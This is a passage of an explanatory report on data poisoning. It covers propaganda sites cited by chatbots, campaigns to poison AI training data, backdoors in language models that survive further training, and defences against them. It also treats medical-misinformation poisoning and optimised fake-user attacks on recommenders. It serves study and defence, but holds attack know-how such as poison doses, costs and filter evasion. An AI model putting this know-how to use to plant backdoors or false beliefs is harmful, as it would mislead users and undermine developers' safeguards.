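The difference between 5% and 33% has several possible causes. The two audits used different prompts and only some of the same chatbots. The reply also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

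The reply attributes the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. The 34 answers that cited Pravda sites all came from narrow prompts. Fourteen answered prompts taken from NewsGuard, and 20 answered prompts that the researchers had matched to specific Pravda stories. No answer about the widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. This fits the idea that a search tool cites Pravda when it finds little else.

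The result is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. The researchers expected a successful campaign to produce citations across all kinds of prompts, but a campaign could succeed only in data voids, where few other sources exist. An attacker might choose topics for that reason. Data voids explain why the planted articles surface, but someone may still have planted them for chatbots to find.

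The reply doesn't rule out a training effect either. About two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims came from Google's Gemini, while nearly all citations of Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini's false answers could have come from training, from search results it didn't cite, or from guesswork. Neither audit compared models trained with and without the Pravda articles, so neither tested for a training effect.

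At least one developer has removed the network's domains from the training data of a model for 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). The developer then found more propaganda in the remaining data and removed about 5% of the Russian documents, selected by topic. Some of the blocked domains were illegal to distribute in the EU, so the developer had a legal reason as well as a technical one to remove them.

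### Reddit groups and Poison Fountain

Some campaigns openly aim to damage AI systems. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, created in January 2026, post absurd false stories, hoping AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported that the group had 45,000 members.

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The story had circulated in the group, and a site that presented itself as a news channel had published it as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that DuckDuckGo's answer cited this site alongside an unrelated ABC News report. The company corrected the answer and said somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature that produced it.

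The rabies answer came from web search. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature generates its answers from the web pages it cites. The answer appeared within weeks of the invented death, and the company could fix it without waiting for a new model. Gray (2026) nevertheless says in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that the language model "absorbed" the story. The group's posts may also end up in training data, but the rabies answer is not evidence that they have.

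Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect training text that will make the companies' models worse, according to Futurism. Red Hot Cyber says the material probably includes code with hard-to-spot errors. Citing the technology site The Register, it also says that five people are involved and that some of them work for major American AI companies. An anonymous organiser appears to be the main source for these claims.

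There seems to be no public evidence that a model has trained on Poison Fountain's material, or performed worse because of it. The finding its supporters cite, that a few hundred documents can affect a large model, concerned a backdoor with a rare trigger. Correct code elsewhere in the corpus would counteract faulty code, so the damage would probably depend on the share of code that is faulty. Raising that share is much harder than adding a few hundred documents.

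### State media in training data

The strongest evidence that an organisation can shape models through training by publishing a lot of free text over many years comes from state media, which governments usually produce for human readers. This isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, since nobody has to plant anything on another person's site.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a widely used set of training corpora, for pages from known state outlets. They found 118 million articles, including 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 crawls, but the share was much higher in some languages with little web text, reaching 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur.

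Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent outlets blocking crawlers, which leaves controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining pages. Part of the rise depends on how outlets are labelled. These figures apply 2025 judgements of each outlet's independence to every year. With 2022 judgements, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

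Finding text in a corpus doesn't show that it changed a model. Li and colleagues tested influence only through search, by giving models state-media articles before asking them about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media published the articles.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified Chinese state-coordinated text in a training corpus. When they trained an existing model further on such text, the model became more favourable towards the Chinese government. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is much better evidence of a training effect than an audit of finished chatbots.

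To connect this result with commercial products, Waight and colleagues asked chatbots about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive. State influence on Chinese training text would produce this pattern, but other differences between Chinese and English writing could contribute to it.

A memorisation test gives more direct evidence of what text a commercial model was trained on. Researchers give the model the first half of a distinctive phrase and check whether it produces the second half. Messing, who co-wrote the study, ran this test on newer models after its original audits of 2023 and 2024. The newer models completed phrases from state-coordinated media substantially more often than the older ones. They also completed more ordinary web text, so the increase may partly reflect better memorisation in general rather than more state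 media in the training data.

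## Which defences protect models trained on text?

In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide defences against poisoned text into methods that clean the data before training, change the training itself, or examine or repair the finished model. Developers can also check a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it.

### Records, hashes and filters

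A provenance record states where each part of a dataset came from and what its owners have done to it since. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) want developers of medical models to keep such records, much as drug makers must disclose the origin of their ingredients. For example, a developer who trains on hospital notes would record which computer systems the notes came from and which dates they cover.

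Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers an attack, because the developer can then find everything else from the same source. They don't show that the text is trustworthy, since a Wikipedia snapshot with excellent provenance can still contain a vandal's edit.

Cryptographic hashes protect some image datasets against swapped files, but they similarly can't detect poison that was already in a file when it was hashed. A fresh crawl of the web has no earlier hashes to compare with.

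Deduplication, which removes repeated passages, stops an attacker from planting the same text thousands of times. It is less effective than it once was, because attackers can now use a language model to write thousands of different versions cheaply.

Anomaly filters look for examples that don't resemble the rest. They can work very well when the attacker inserts an odd word as a trigger. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) used a language model to find the most out-of-place word in each training example, then kept the words that were strongly associated with one label. It deleted an example if removing the suspicious word changed the poisoned classifier's prediction. The method found every trigger in its tests and removed 95% of the poison examples, with few false alarms.

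Some attacks leave no unusual word for a defence to find. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) concluded that no existing defence worked against all text backdoors, and that most applied only to classifiers. One defence in its comparison lowered an attack's success rate by 24 percentage points, to 69%, but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by 6 points.

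Newer filters have done no better against poison that resembles ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied an attack that makes a model reveal other people's training examples. The researchers mixed 100 poison examples that looked like normal mathematics exercises into 5,040 clean ones, then tried to find the poison with three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge.

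The best detector caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. The judge caught 4%, and more than 98% of the examples it flagged were clean. It flagged nearly 5% of the dataset, so it did no better than picking the same number of examples at random.

The filters in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments had false alarms too. When Draganov and colleagues gave their judge no information about the attack, it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of the poisoned ones. The judge chose which themes to treat as suspicious after reading a sample, and those themes evidently had little to do with the poison. On a standard backdoor dataset, the same kind of judge caught all the poison but also flagged 6% of the clean examples.

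False alarms matter less in pretraining than these figures suggest. Suppose 250 of a corpus's 260 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 238 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones. That is too many to review, but the developer could delete them all, since web filters already discard most pages. About 12 poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor in the largest pretraining experiment.

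If a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 5,000 to get 250 past it, so even an imperfect filter can make an attack much harder. However, the filter is unlikely to catch 95% if the attacker can test drafts against a similar one.

### Looking inside the model

Poison that looks normal to a reader may still stand out inside a model trained on it. A neural classifier turns each input into a vector before choosing a label. If the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, training tends to make it prominent in that vector. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poison examples:

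1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Collect its vectors for all examples with the same label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

The score of example $x_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

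where $R(x_i)$ is its vector and $\bar R$ is the average.

The method needs the poison to have a strong effect on the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with one label is poison, and the average poison vector is a distance $\Delta$ from the average clean one. This gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in the direction of the poison. If the natural variance is much larger, $v$ will point somewhere else and the scores will pick out unusual clean examples. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

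$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction. When 5% of the examples are poison, the gap must be about 11 times $\sigma$. When 0.1% are poison, it must be about 77 times $\sigma$. The method may work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with 5,000 clean images per label and 250 or 500 poisoned ones added to a single label. In their main examples, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images before cleaning. After cleaning, the error rate on those images was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

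The method always deletes clean data as well, because it removes 1.5 times as many examples from each label as the developer thinks are poisoned. A developer who allowed for 250 poisoned images per label would delete 3,750 images across ten labels. If only one label was poisoned, at least 3,500 of those would be clean.

Activation clustering looks for two groups of examples instead of one direction. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a poisoned model gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It might label one film review negative because the reviewer complains, and another because the review contains the trigger. They recorded the activity of the model's last hidden layer for each example, compressed it, and used a standard algorithm to split the examples with each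 label into two clusters.

The algorithm produces two clusters even when there is no poison, so the developer has to decide whether either one is suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing their sizes, since clean data tended to split roughly in half while poison formed a smaller cluster. A slower check is to train a new model without one cluster and see how it labels the removed examples. If it mostly gives them a label other than their original one, they are probably poison.

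In experiments on images and film reviews, the algorithm put more than 99% of the poison in a different cluster from the clean data. The review experiment was only a preliminary test on text, and it used an obvious trigger and deliberately wrong labels. The comparison of cluster sizes assumes that poison is a minority of the examples with a given label.

Both methods have failed on subtler attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on poisoned images with no visible trigger, and gave it an advantage by specifying which label was poisoned. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned and the method flagged 135, but in most tests it flagged only clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activation clustering has trouble when the trigger is as small as a single pixel.

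Draganov and colleagues tried both defences on *Phantom Transfer* data. Averaged over the four subjects, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's choice 63% of the time after cleaning with spectral signatures and 50% after activation clustering, compared with 60% after random deletion.

This test wasn't quite fair, because the vectors came from a separate sentence-embedding model that had never trained on the poison. Tran and colleagues found that their method failed on raw images and needed a trained model to amplify the trigger. The poisoned model's own vectors might have revealed more.

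The web text used to pretrain language models also lacks the labels that both methods rely on. A classifier's developer can compare all the "negative" reviews with one another, but web text isn't sorted into a few groups like this. A language model's developer would also have to train the model twice, once to find the poison and again after removing it, which would roughly double the cost of pretraining.

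### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some defences change how the model trains. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists several, such as adding noise during training and penalising large changes in the weights. These may reduce the effect of poisoned data, but they usually offer no guarantee against an attacker who knows about them.

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated number of poison examples cannot change a given output, whatever they contain. The simplest is Deep Partition Aggregation, developed for image classifiers (Levine and Feizi, 2020). It assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts using a hash of the example, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. The hash depends only on the example, so adding one poison example affects one part and at most one vote.

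If the winning label gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_2$, the number of added examples that the vote can tolerate is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

with one extra vote subtracted from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. The gap is divided by two because a model that switches sides takes a vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up.

Suppose 101 models classify a film review, with 70 voting "negative" and 31 voting "positive". Nineteen poison examples cannot change the result, because even if each one flips a vote, "negative" still wins by 51 to 50. A twentieth could reverse it. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, which can affect two models, so the same vote can withstand only nine alterations.

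Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, but against only 20 on traffic signs and nine on small photographs. Digits are easy enough that a model can learn to recognise them from a tiny part of the dataset. On harder tasks, models trained on small parts make more mistakes and disagree more, so the gaps between vote counts shrink.

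This trade-off makes the method impractical for pretraining a large model. Even if every model agreed, tolerating 250 poisoned documents would require 501 models. Splitting a corpus of 11 trillion tokens between them would give each about 22 billion, enough to train a model with only 1.1 billion parameters by the usual rule of thumb. Giving each model a full-sized corpus of its own would take 501 times as much text and computing power. Either way, answering each question would require running all 501 models.

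Voting is also awkward for chatbots because two models can agree on a label but will almost never write the same essay.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no method trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poison examples. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of this limit if each model learns as efficiently as possible, so a better method might not help much. The limit is still a conjecture, but it suggests that certified defences will stay weak for any task that requires a lot of data.

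TextGuard, a 2024 defence for text classifiers, divides the training data by word instead of by example. It uses a hash to assign every word in the vocabulary to a group, and trains each model only on the words in one group. A three-word trigger can therefore reach at most three models, and the others receive the same input with or without it. If nine models vote 7 to 2, only a trigger of three or more words could change the result.

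TextGuard's guarantee depends on the length of the trigger, so it can hold even when there are many poison examples. But each model receives only scattered words from a sentence, which makes its task harder. The guarantee also doesn't help much against a trigger such as a writing style, which can involve any number of words.

### Audits and clean retraining

An audit looks for planted behaviour in a finished model. Asking a model simple questions always exposed the preference for Reagan planted in *Phantom Transfer*, but the false-alarm rate was 30%. If those rates held for models in general and one model in 100 were poisoned, auditing 100 models would produce about 30 false alarms and one correct detection.

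Draganov and colleagues also tried writing the first few words of an answer and letting the model finish it, with mixed results. They suggest that auditors also compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which wouldn't require them to guess the right question.

A developer who suspects a backdoor can continue training the model on clean data. This weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and they think it may eventually remove some backdoors. But backdoors in command-line agents survived three further stages of training. Goh and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic in which planted backdoors survived fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

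Graf and colleagues warn that retraining the model from scratch may be the only remedy for a poisoned pretraining corpus. Retraining removes the poison only if the developer knows which data to leave out, so good provenance records could make a large difference. Without them, the new model might learn the same backdoor.

### Medical misinformation

Backdoor audits look for behaviour that appears only with a trigger, but poison can also consist of ordinary false claims, which affect the model's answers without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this with The Pile, a public training corpus. They chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mentioned these topics.

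The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered corpus gave more false information about the targeted topics. They also gave more harmful answers about medical topics that the attack hadn't targeted.

Much smaller doses still had an effect. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes a study in which Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles they used cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at this dose more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The poison didn't cause all of those errors, because clean models make medical mistakes too.

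Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the number of poisoned articles must grow in proportion to the corpus. This seems reasonable for vaccines, since a larger corpus would also contain a larger amount of accurate text about them. Alber and colleagues edited the corpus themselves, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get the articles past a developer's filters.

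The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Goh and colleagues point out that early benchmarks of this kind mostly test recall, using exam questions with a fixed set of answers. A model can pick the right option in an exam and still make false claims when it writes freely. Misinformation about one topic would also affect only a few questions in a broad exam.

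Goh and colleagues recommend tests that require a model to work through a complicated case, where they expect faulty reasoning to show. The idea is sensible, but they don't report testing it on poisoned models. TechSpot reports that attempts to fix the models with better prompts or instruction tuning didn't work.

### Checking outputs and limiting actions

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the relationships stated between them are supported by a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, says the check runs in near-real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

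The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content it catches (recall, $R$) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision, $P$), was 85.7%. The precision follows from these two figures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{1.838 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms could be much higher in ordinary use. For example, if half of the test material was harmful, a precision of 80% means the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless material. At the same error rates, if only 7% of the material were harmful, fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

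Even so, checking outputs has an important advantage over filtering training data, because the developer doesn't need to know whether an error came from an attack, an honest mistake on the web, or a hallucination. But developers can't use a knowledge graph to check claims about a treatment too new to be in it, and most subjects have no comparable database. Checking outputs would also be little use against a planted preference for one company, since a preference isn't a factual error.

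Developers can also filter inputs, for example by removing words that make a sentence improbable. This may disable a nonsense trigger, but not a trigger that is a common product name.

Restricting what an agent can do on a computer may be more reliable than trying to recognise poison. Goh and colleagues recommend giving a model access only to the tools its task requires, checking each requested action against those permissions, and asking a person to approve important actions. In their example, an AI assistant in a hospital can draft a change to a patient's medication, but a clinician must approve it before it enters the record. A backdoor could still make the assistant draft a dangerous change, which the clinician would have to notice.

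## How do fake users change what a recommender suggests?

An attacker can poison a recommender by opening accounts and rating items, because collaborative filtering learns from every account's ratings. Researchers call this a shilling attack, or profile injection. Each fake user gives the target item a very high rating (or a very low one, to demote it) and also rates other items, known as filler items. The filler ratings make the fake user resemble real users, so that its rating of the target item affects what the system recommends to them.

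### How one fake user changes a prediction

In this invented table, Dev has not seen Film T, which the attacker wants to promote.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fake user | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A standard neighbourhood method predicts user $u$'s rating of item $i$ as

$$p_{ui} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\,(r_{vi} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

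Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, and the sums run over the most similar users who have rated the item. The weight $w_{uv}$ is the correlation between the ratings that users $u$ and $v$ gave to the items they have both rated. Subtracting each similar user's average $\bar r_v$ adjusts for people who rate everything highly.

Dev's average is 3. Ana's ratings of Films A to C rise and fall exactly in step with Dev's, so Ana's weight is 1, while Ben's is 0.5. Ana rated Film T 1.5 points below Ana's own average, and Ben rated it exactly at Ben's. Without the fake user, the prediction for Dev is

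$$3 + \frac{1\times(-1.5) + 0.5\times 0}{1 + 0.5} = 2$$

The fake user gives Films A to C their average ratings, rounded to whole numbers. These happen to correlate perfectly with Dev's ratings, so the fake user's weight is also 1. The fake user rates Film T 1.5 points above its own average. This cancels out Ana's low rating and raises the prediction to 3. A second identical fake user would raise the prediction to 3.4.

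The attacker needed to know only the films' average ratings, not Dev's own. Many people's tastes partly follow the average, so one such profile can resemble many users. If the fake user had given Films A to C ratings of 2, 4 and 3, its correlation with Dev would have been −0.5. Many systems ignore users with negative correlations, and in those systems this profile would not have affected Dev's recommendations.

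### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

The classic types of fake profile differ in their filler ratings. A random profile gives filler items ratings scattered around the site-wide average. An average profile rates each filler item close to that item's own average, which many sites display. A bandwagon profile includes some very popular or well-liked items, so that the fake user has something in common with as many real users as possible.

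Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested random and average profiles on data from MovieLens, a film recommender that their research group runs. The data contained about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Lam and Riedl added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote or demote 22 films. The table shows the results of promoting films with 100 fake users, on a five-point rating scale.

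| Method | Fake profile | Average rise in predicted rating | Increase in places in users' top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 1,649% |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 1,918% |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 229% |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 117% |

The user-based method works like the example above. The attack with average profiles raised the average number of the 22 films in each user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11. Comparing each user with 500 neighbours instead of 20 gave no protection.

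The item-based method predicts Dev's rating of a film from Dev's own ratings of similar films. Fake users can change which films count as similar, but their ratings never enter the prediction directly, which probably explains why the method was harder to manipulate. Against this method, random profiles meant to demote the target films instead made them appear more often in users' lists, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

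The 100 fake users amounted to only 1.3% of the real ones, but they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings because each rated all 3,404 films on the site. That would also have made them easy to spot, since hardly anyone rates that many films. Later researchers usually limited each fake user to a few dozen ratings.

### Promoting one item or degrading the whole system

In Lam and Riedl's tests, the average prediction error never rose by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale. An operator who watched only that figure would probably have missed even the attack that filled a quarter of users' top 40.

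*AlignPoison* (2026) calls poisoning untargeted if the attacker wants to degrade the whole system and targeted if the attacker wants to promote a specific item. Attackers can also choose which users to influence. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on all users from attacks on one group, such as women. Attacks on one group may look less suspicious because they can avoid users who would find the recommendations odd, such as a classical music lover who might wonder why a site keeps recommending heavy metal.

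Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, expressed both aims in one formula. For a single target item $t$, the attacker tries to maximise

$$\mu_1 \sum_{\text{unrated }(u,i)} (\hat r_{ui} - \bar r_{ui})^2 \;+\; \mu_2 \sum_u \hat r_{ut}$$

where $\hat r_{ui}$ is the prediction for user $u$ and item $i$ after the attack and $\bar r_{ui}$ is the prediction without it. The first sum measures how far the attack moves all the predictions, and the second measures how high the target item's predicted ratings are.

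The attacker's objective weights disruption by $\mu_1$ and promotion of the target item by $\mu_2$, so setting either weight to zero leaves only the other goal. A negative $\mu_1$ penalises changes to other predictions, so the attacker promotes the item while changing those predictions as little as possible.

The disruption term compares the new predictions with the old ones, not with what users like. A high value therefore means that recommendations changed a lot, but it doesn't measure how much worse they got. Li and colleagues also report their results this way, so their "error" after an attack is the distance from the clean system's predictions.

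### Calculating the fake ratings

The classic fake profiles follow simple rules that don't depend on how the recommender works. Li and colleagues instead chose the fake ratings by solving an optimisation problem with the recommender's training nested inside it. An attacker who poisons text faces a similar problem. They assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and every real rating, which they acknowledged seems extreme, because they wanted to study the worst case.

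Their targets were two kinds of matrix factorisation, tested on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. Matrix factorisation makes the calculation easier than it is for a language model, because a simple equation describes the best fit. If each user and item has a single number instead of a vector, and the users' numbers $x_u$ are fixed, the best number for an item is

$$y = \frac{\sum_u x_u r_u}{\lambda + \sum_u x_u^2}$$

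The sums run over everyone who rated the item, $r_u$ is a user's rating, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the numbers from growing too large. Raising one fake user's rating by a point moves $y$ by that user's number divided by the denominator. The attacker can therefore calculate how to change the fake ratings to help the attack, adjust them all slightly, refit the model and repeat.

The calculation is approximate because it treats the real users' numbers as fixed when it works out each adjustment, although a full refit would change them too. The resulting fake users were still more effective than fake users with random ratings, both at disrupting predictions and at raising the predicted ratings of a chosen film. A second version, which made the fake users' choices of film look more normal, was slightly weaker but harder to detect.

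A high predicted rating doesn't guarantee that anyone sees the item. Users see only the top K items, so an item that climbs from 300th place to 11th still doesn't appear in a top-ten list. Later attacks therefore tried to raise the hit ratio directly, which is the share of users shown the target item. The hit ratio is hard to optimize because it changes in jumps and doesn't measure progress between them.

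Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, replaced the hit ratio with a smooth score. For each item $i$ on a user's list, the attacker pays a penalty of

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_t)/b}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_t$ are the system's scores for that item and the target, and $b$ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 1 if the listed item is far ahead of the target, 0.5 if they are level, and close to 0 if the target is far ahead. Small improvements now count, so the search can follow them. The attack also lets ratings take fractional values during the search and designs the fake users one at a time.

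It targeted a recommender that links each user to the items they have rated. To make recommendations for Dev, the system simulates a random walk that starts at Dev, moves to a film Dev rated, then to someone else who rated that film, then to another of that person's films, and so on. Higher ratings make a link more likely to be followed, and at each step the walk may jump back to Dev. In symbols,

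$$p = (1-\alpha)\,Q\,p + \alpha\,e$$

where $p$ lists the share of time the walk spends at each user and item, $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving along each link, $\alpha$ is the chance of jumping back, and $e$ marks Dev as the starting point. The system recommends the unseen films where the walk spends the most time.

A fake user who rates both Film A and Film T creates a new path from Dev to Film T through Film A. The attacker looks for the filler items that bring the target item close to as many real users as possible. In their main tests, Fang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings.

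*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* extended the optimisation approach to the older neighbourhood methods in 2019, so the approach now covers every main type of collaborative filtering.

### Influence functions

To choose the best fake ratings, an attacker needs to know how training data affects predictions. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were added, removed or given a different weight, without retraining the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this older statistical technique to modern machine learning, mainly to find the training examples most responsible for a prediction.

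If example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\zeta$, the model's best-fitting weights $\theta^*$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\zeta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows which way this one example pulls the weights. The matrix $H$ measures how steeply the total error rises when the weights move away from their best values, and so how strongly the rest of the data counteracts that pull. The one-step forecast that Wallace and colleagues used for text is similar but leaves out $H$.

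A very simple model predicts a film's rating as the average of its existing ratings. Suppose four ratings average 3 and somebody adds a 5. The formula takes the difference between the new rating and the old average, $5 - 3 = 2$, and divides it by four, the number of earlier ratings. The estimated new average is therefore $3 + 2/4 = 3.5$, while the true one is 3.4.

The estimate gets worse as the change gets larger. If somebody adds four ratings of 5, the same method predicts an average of 5, but the true average is 4. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out this weakness for groups of examples and proposes a more accurate formula. The theory also assumes a smooth model with a single best fit. Neural networks don't have a single best fit, but Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be useful for them.

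In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) used influence functions to choose which real users to focus on when attacking a matrix factorisation recommender. For each real user, they estimated how much removing that user's ratings would change the predictions for the target item. They kept a few hundred users with the largest effects, then chose fake ratings that would move the target item up those users' recommendation lists.

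The attack worked very well, but influence functions contributed less than the paper's title suggests. On data from the review site Yelp, with fake users equal to 0.5% of real ones, the attack raised the target item's hit ratio from 0.15% to 22.6%. The same attack without influence functions, aimed at all real users, reached 23.0%. Influence functions gave slightly better results in the other nine comparisons of this kind. They mattered more when the attack could consider only a few hundred real users, since choosing that many users at random gave a hit ratio of 16.5%.

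### Neural recommenders

Neural recommenders use a network to combine the numbers that describe a user and an item, so no simple equation gives the best fit. Retraining the network after every small change to a fake rating would take far too long. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) therefore chose fake ratings without retraining after each change.

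The researchers trained a copy of the recommender to predict real users' behaviour accurately while also ranking the target item highly. The copy approximates the real system after a successful attack. They then added a fake user to the copy and chose the items it predicted that user would pick as the fake user's filler items, since a recommender normally gives its highest scores to items that a user has actually rated. The method also favours filler items that earlier fake users haven't rated, so that the target item becomes linked to a wider range of items.

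In the main tests, the attacker knew the network's design, settings and training data. The attack still worked when the attacker had only 30% of the ratings.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which fake users didn't automatically rate the target item. The simpler attacks then had no effect, but their new attack still raised the hit ratio from 0.25% to 0.64% with 5% fake users. This version looks like a counterpart to the concealed poison examples in text, which never mention the trigger. But fake users could still rate the target item if the method picked it as one of their highest-scoring items, so the test doesn't show that they can promote an item without rating it.

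### How many people the attacks reached

The table compares the attacks with known hit ratios, all for top-ten lists. "Best older attack" is the strongest earlier method in the same test. The last column is the number of extra real users shown the target item divided by the number of fake users.

| Recommender | Data | Target items | Fake users | Hit ratio before | Best older attack | New attack | Extra real users per fake user |
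|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | Amazon videos | Unpopular | 1% | 0.01% | 3.2% | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| Graph-based | MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | Unpopular | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.42% | 0.4 |
| Matrix factorisation | Yelp | Random | 0.5% | 0.15% | 17.6% | 22.6% | 45 |
| Matrix factorisation | Amazon music | Random | 0.5% | 0.17% | 10.2% | 15.2% | 30 |
| Neural | Last.fm | Unpopular | 5% | 0.03% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.3 |
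| Neural | MovieLens, 1 million ratings | Unpopular | 5% | 0% | 0.34% | 0.60% | 0.1 |

The older attacks in the matrix factorisation rows come from Li and colleagues, who did not publish hit ratios themselves. The new attack did better partly because it aimed at the top ten recommendations, while the older ones aimed at predicted ratings. The gap nearly closed as fake users were added. With 5% fake users, the new attack reached 68% of Yelp users and the older ones reached 64%.

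The studies mostly report their results as multiples, which can make small effects sound large. Huang and colleagues report that their attack on the Last.fm music data increased an unpopular item's hit ratio by more than 50 times. The attacker needed 35 fake accounts to raise the item's reach from almost nobody to about 11 of the 701 real users in the data. In every test of the neural recommender in the table, the fake accounts outnumbered the real users the item reached.

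Matrix factorisation was far easier to manipulate than the graph-based system. The rows aren't a fair comparison because they use different data and different amounts of poison, but Fang and colleagues' 2018 study tested both methods on the same Amazon video data. Random profiles equal to 1% of real users gave randomly chosen target items a hit ratio of 41% with matrix factorisation and 3.8% with the graph-based system.

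The likely reason is that this kind of matrix factorisation learns only from existing ratings. If an obscure item's only ratings are a few dozen fives, the system predicts a high rating for almost everybody. The neural recommender learned from whether users had rated an item at all and counted missing ratings as zeros, so an item given fives by 5% of accounts still looked like one most people ignore.

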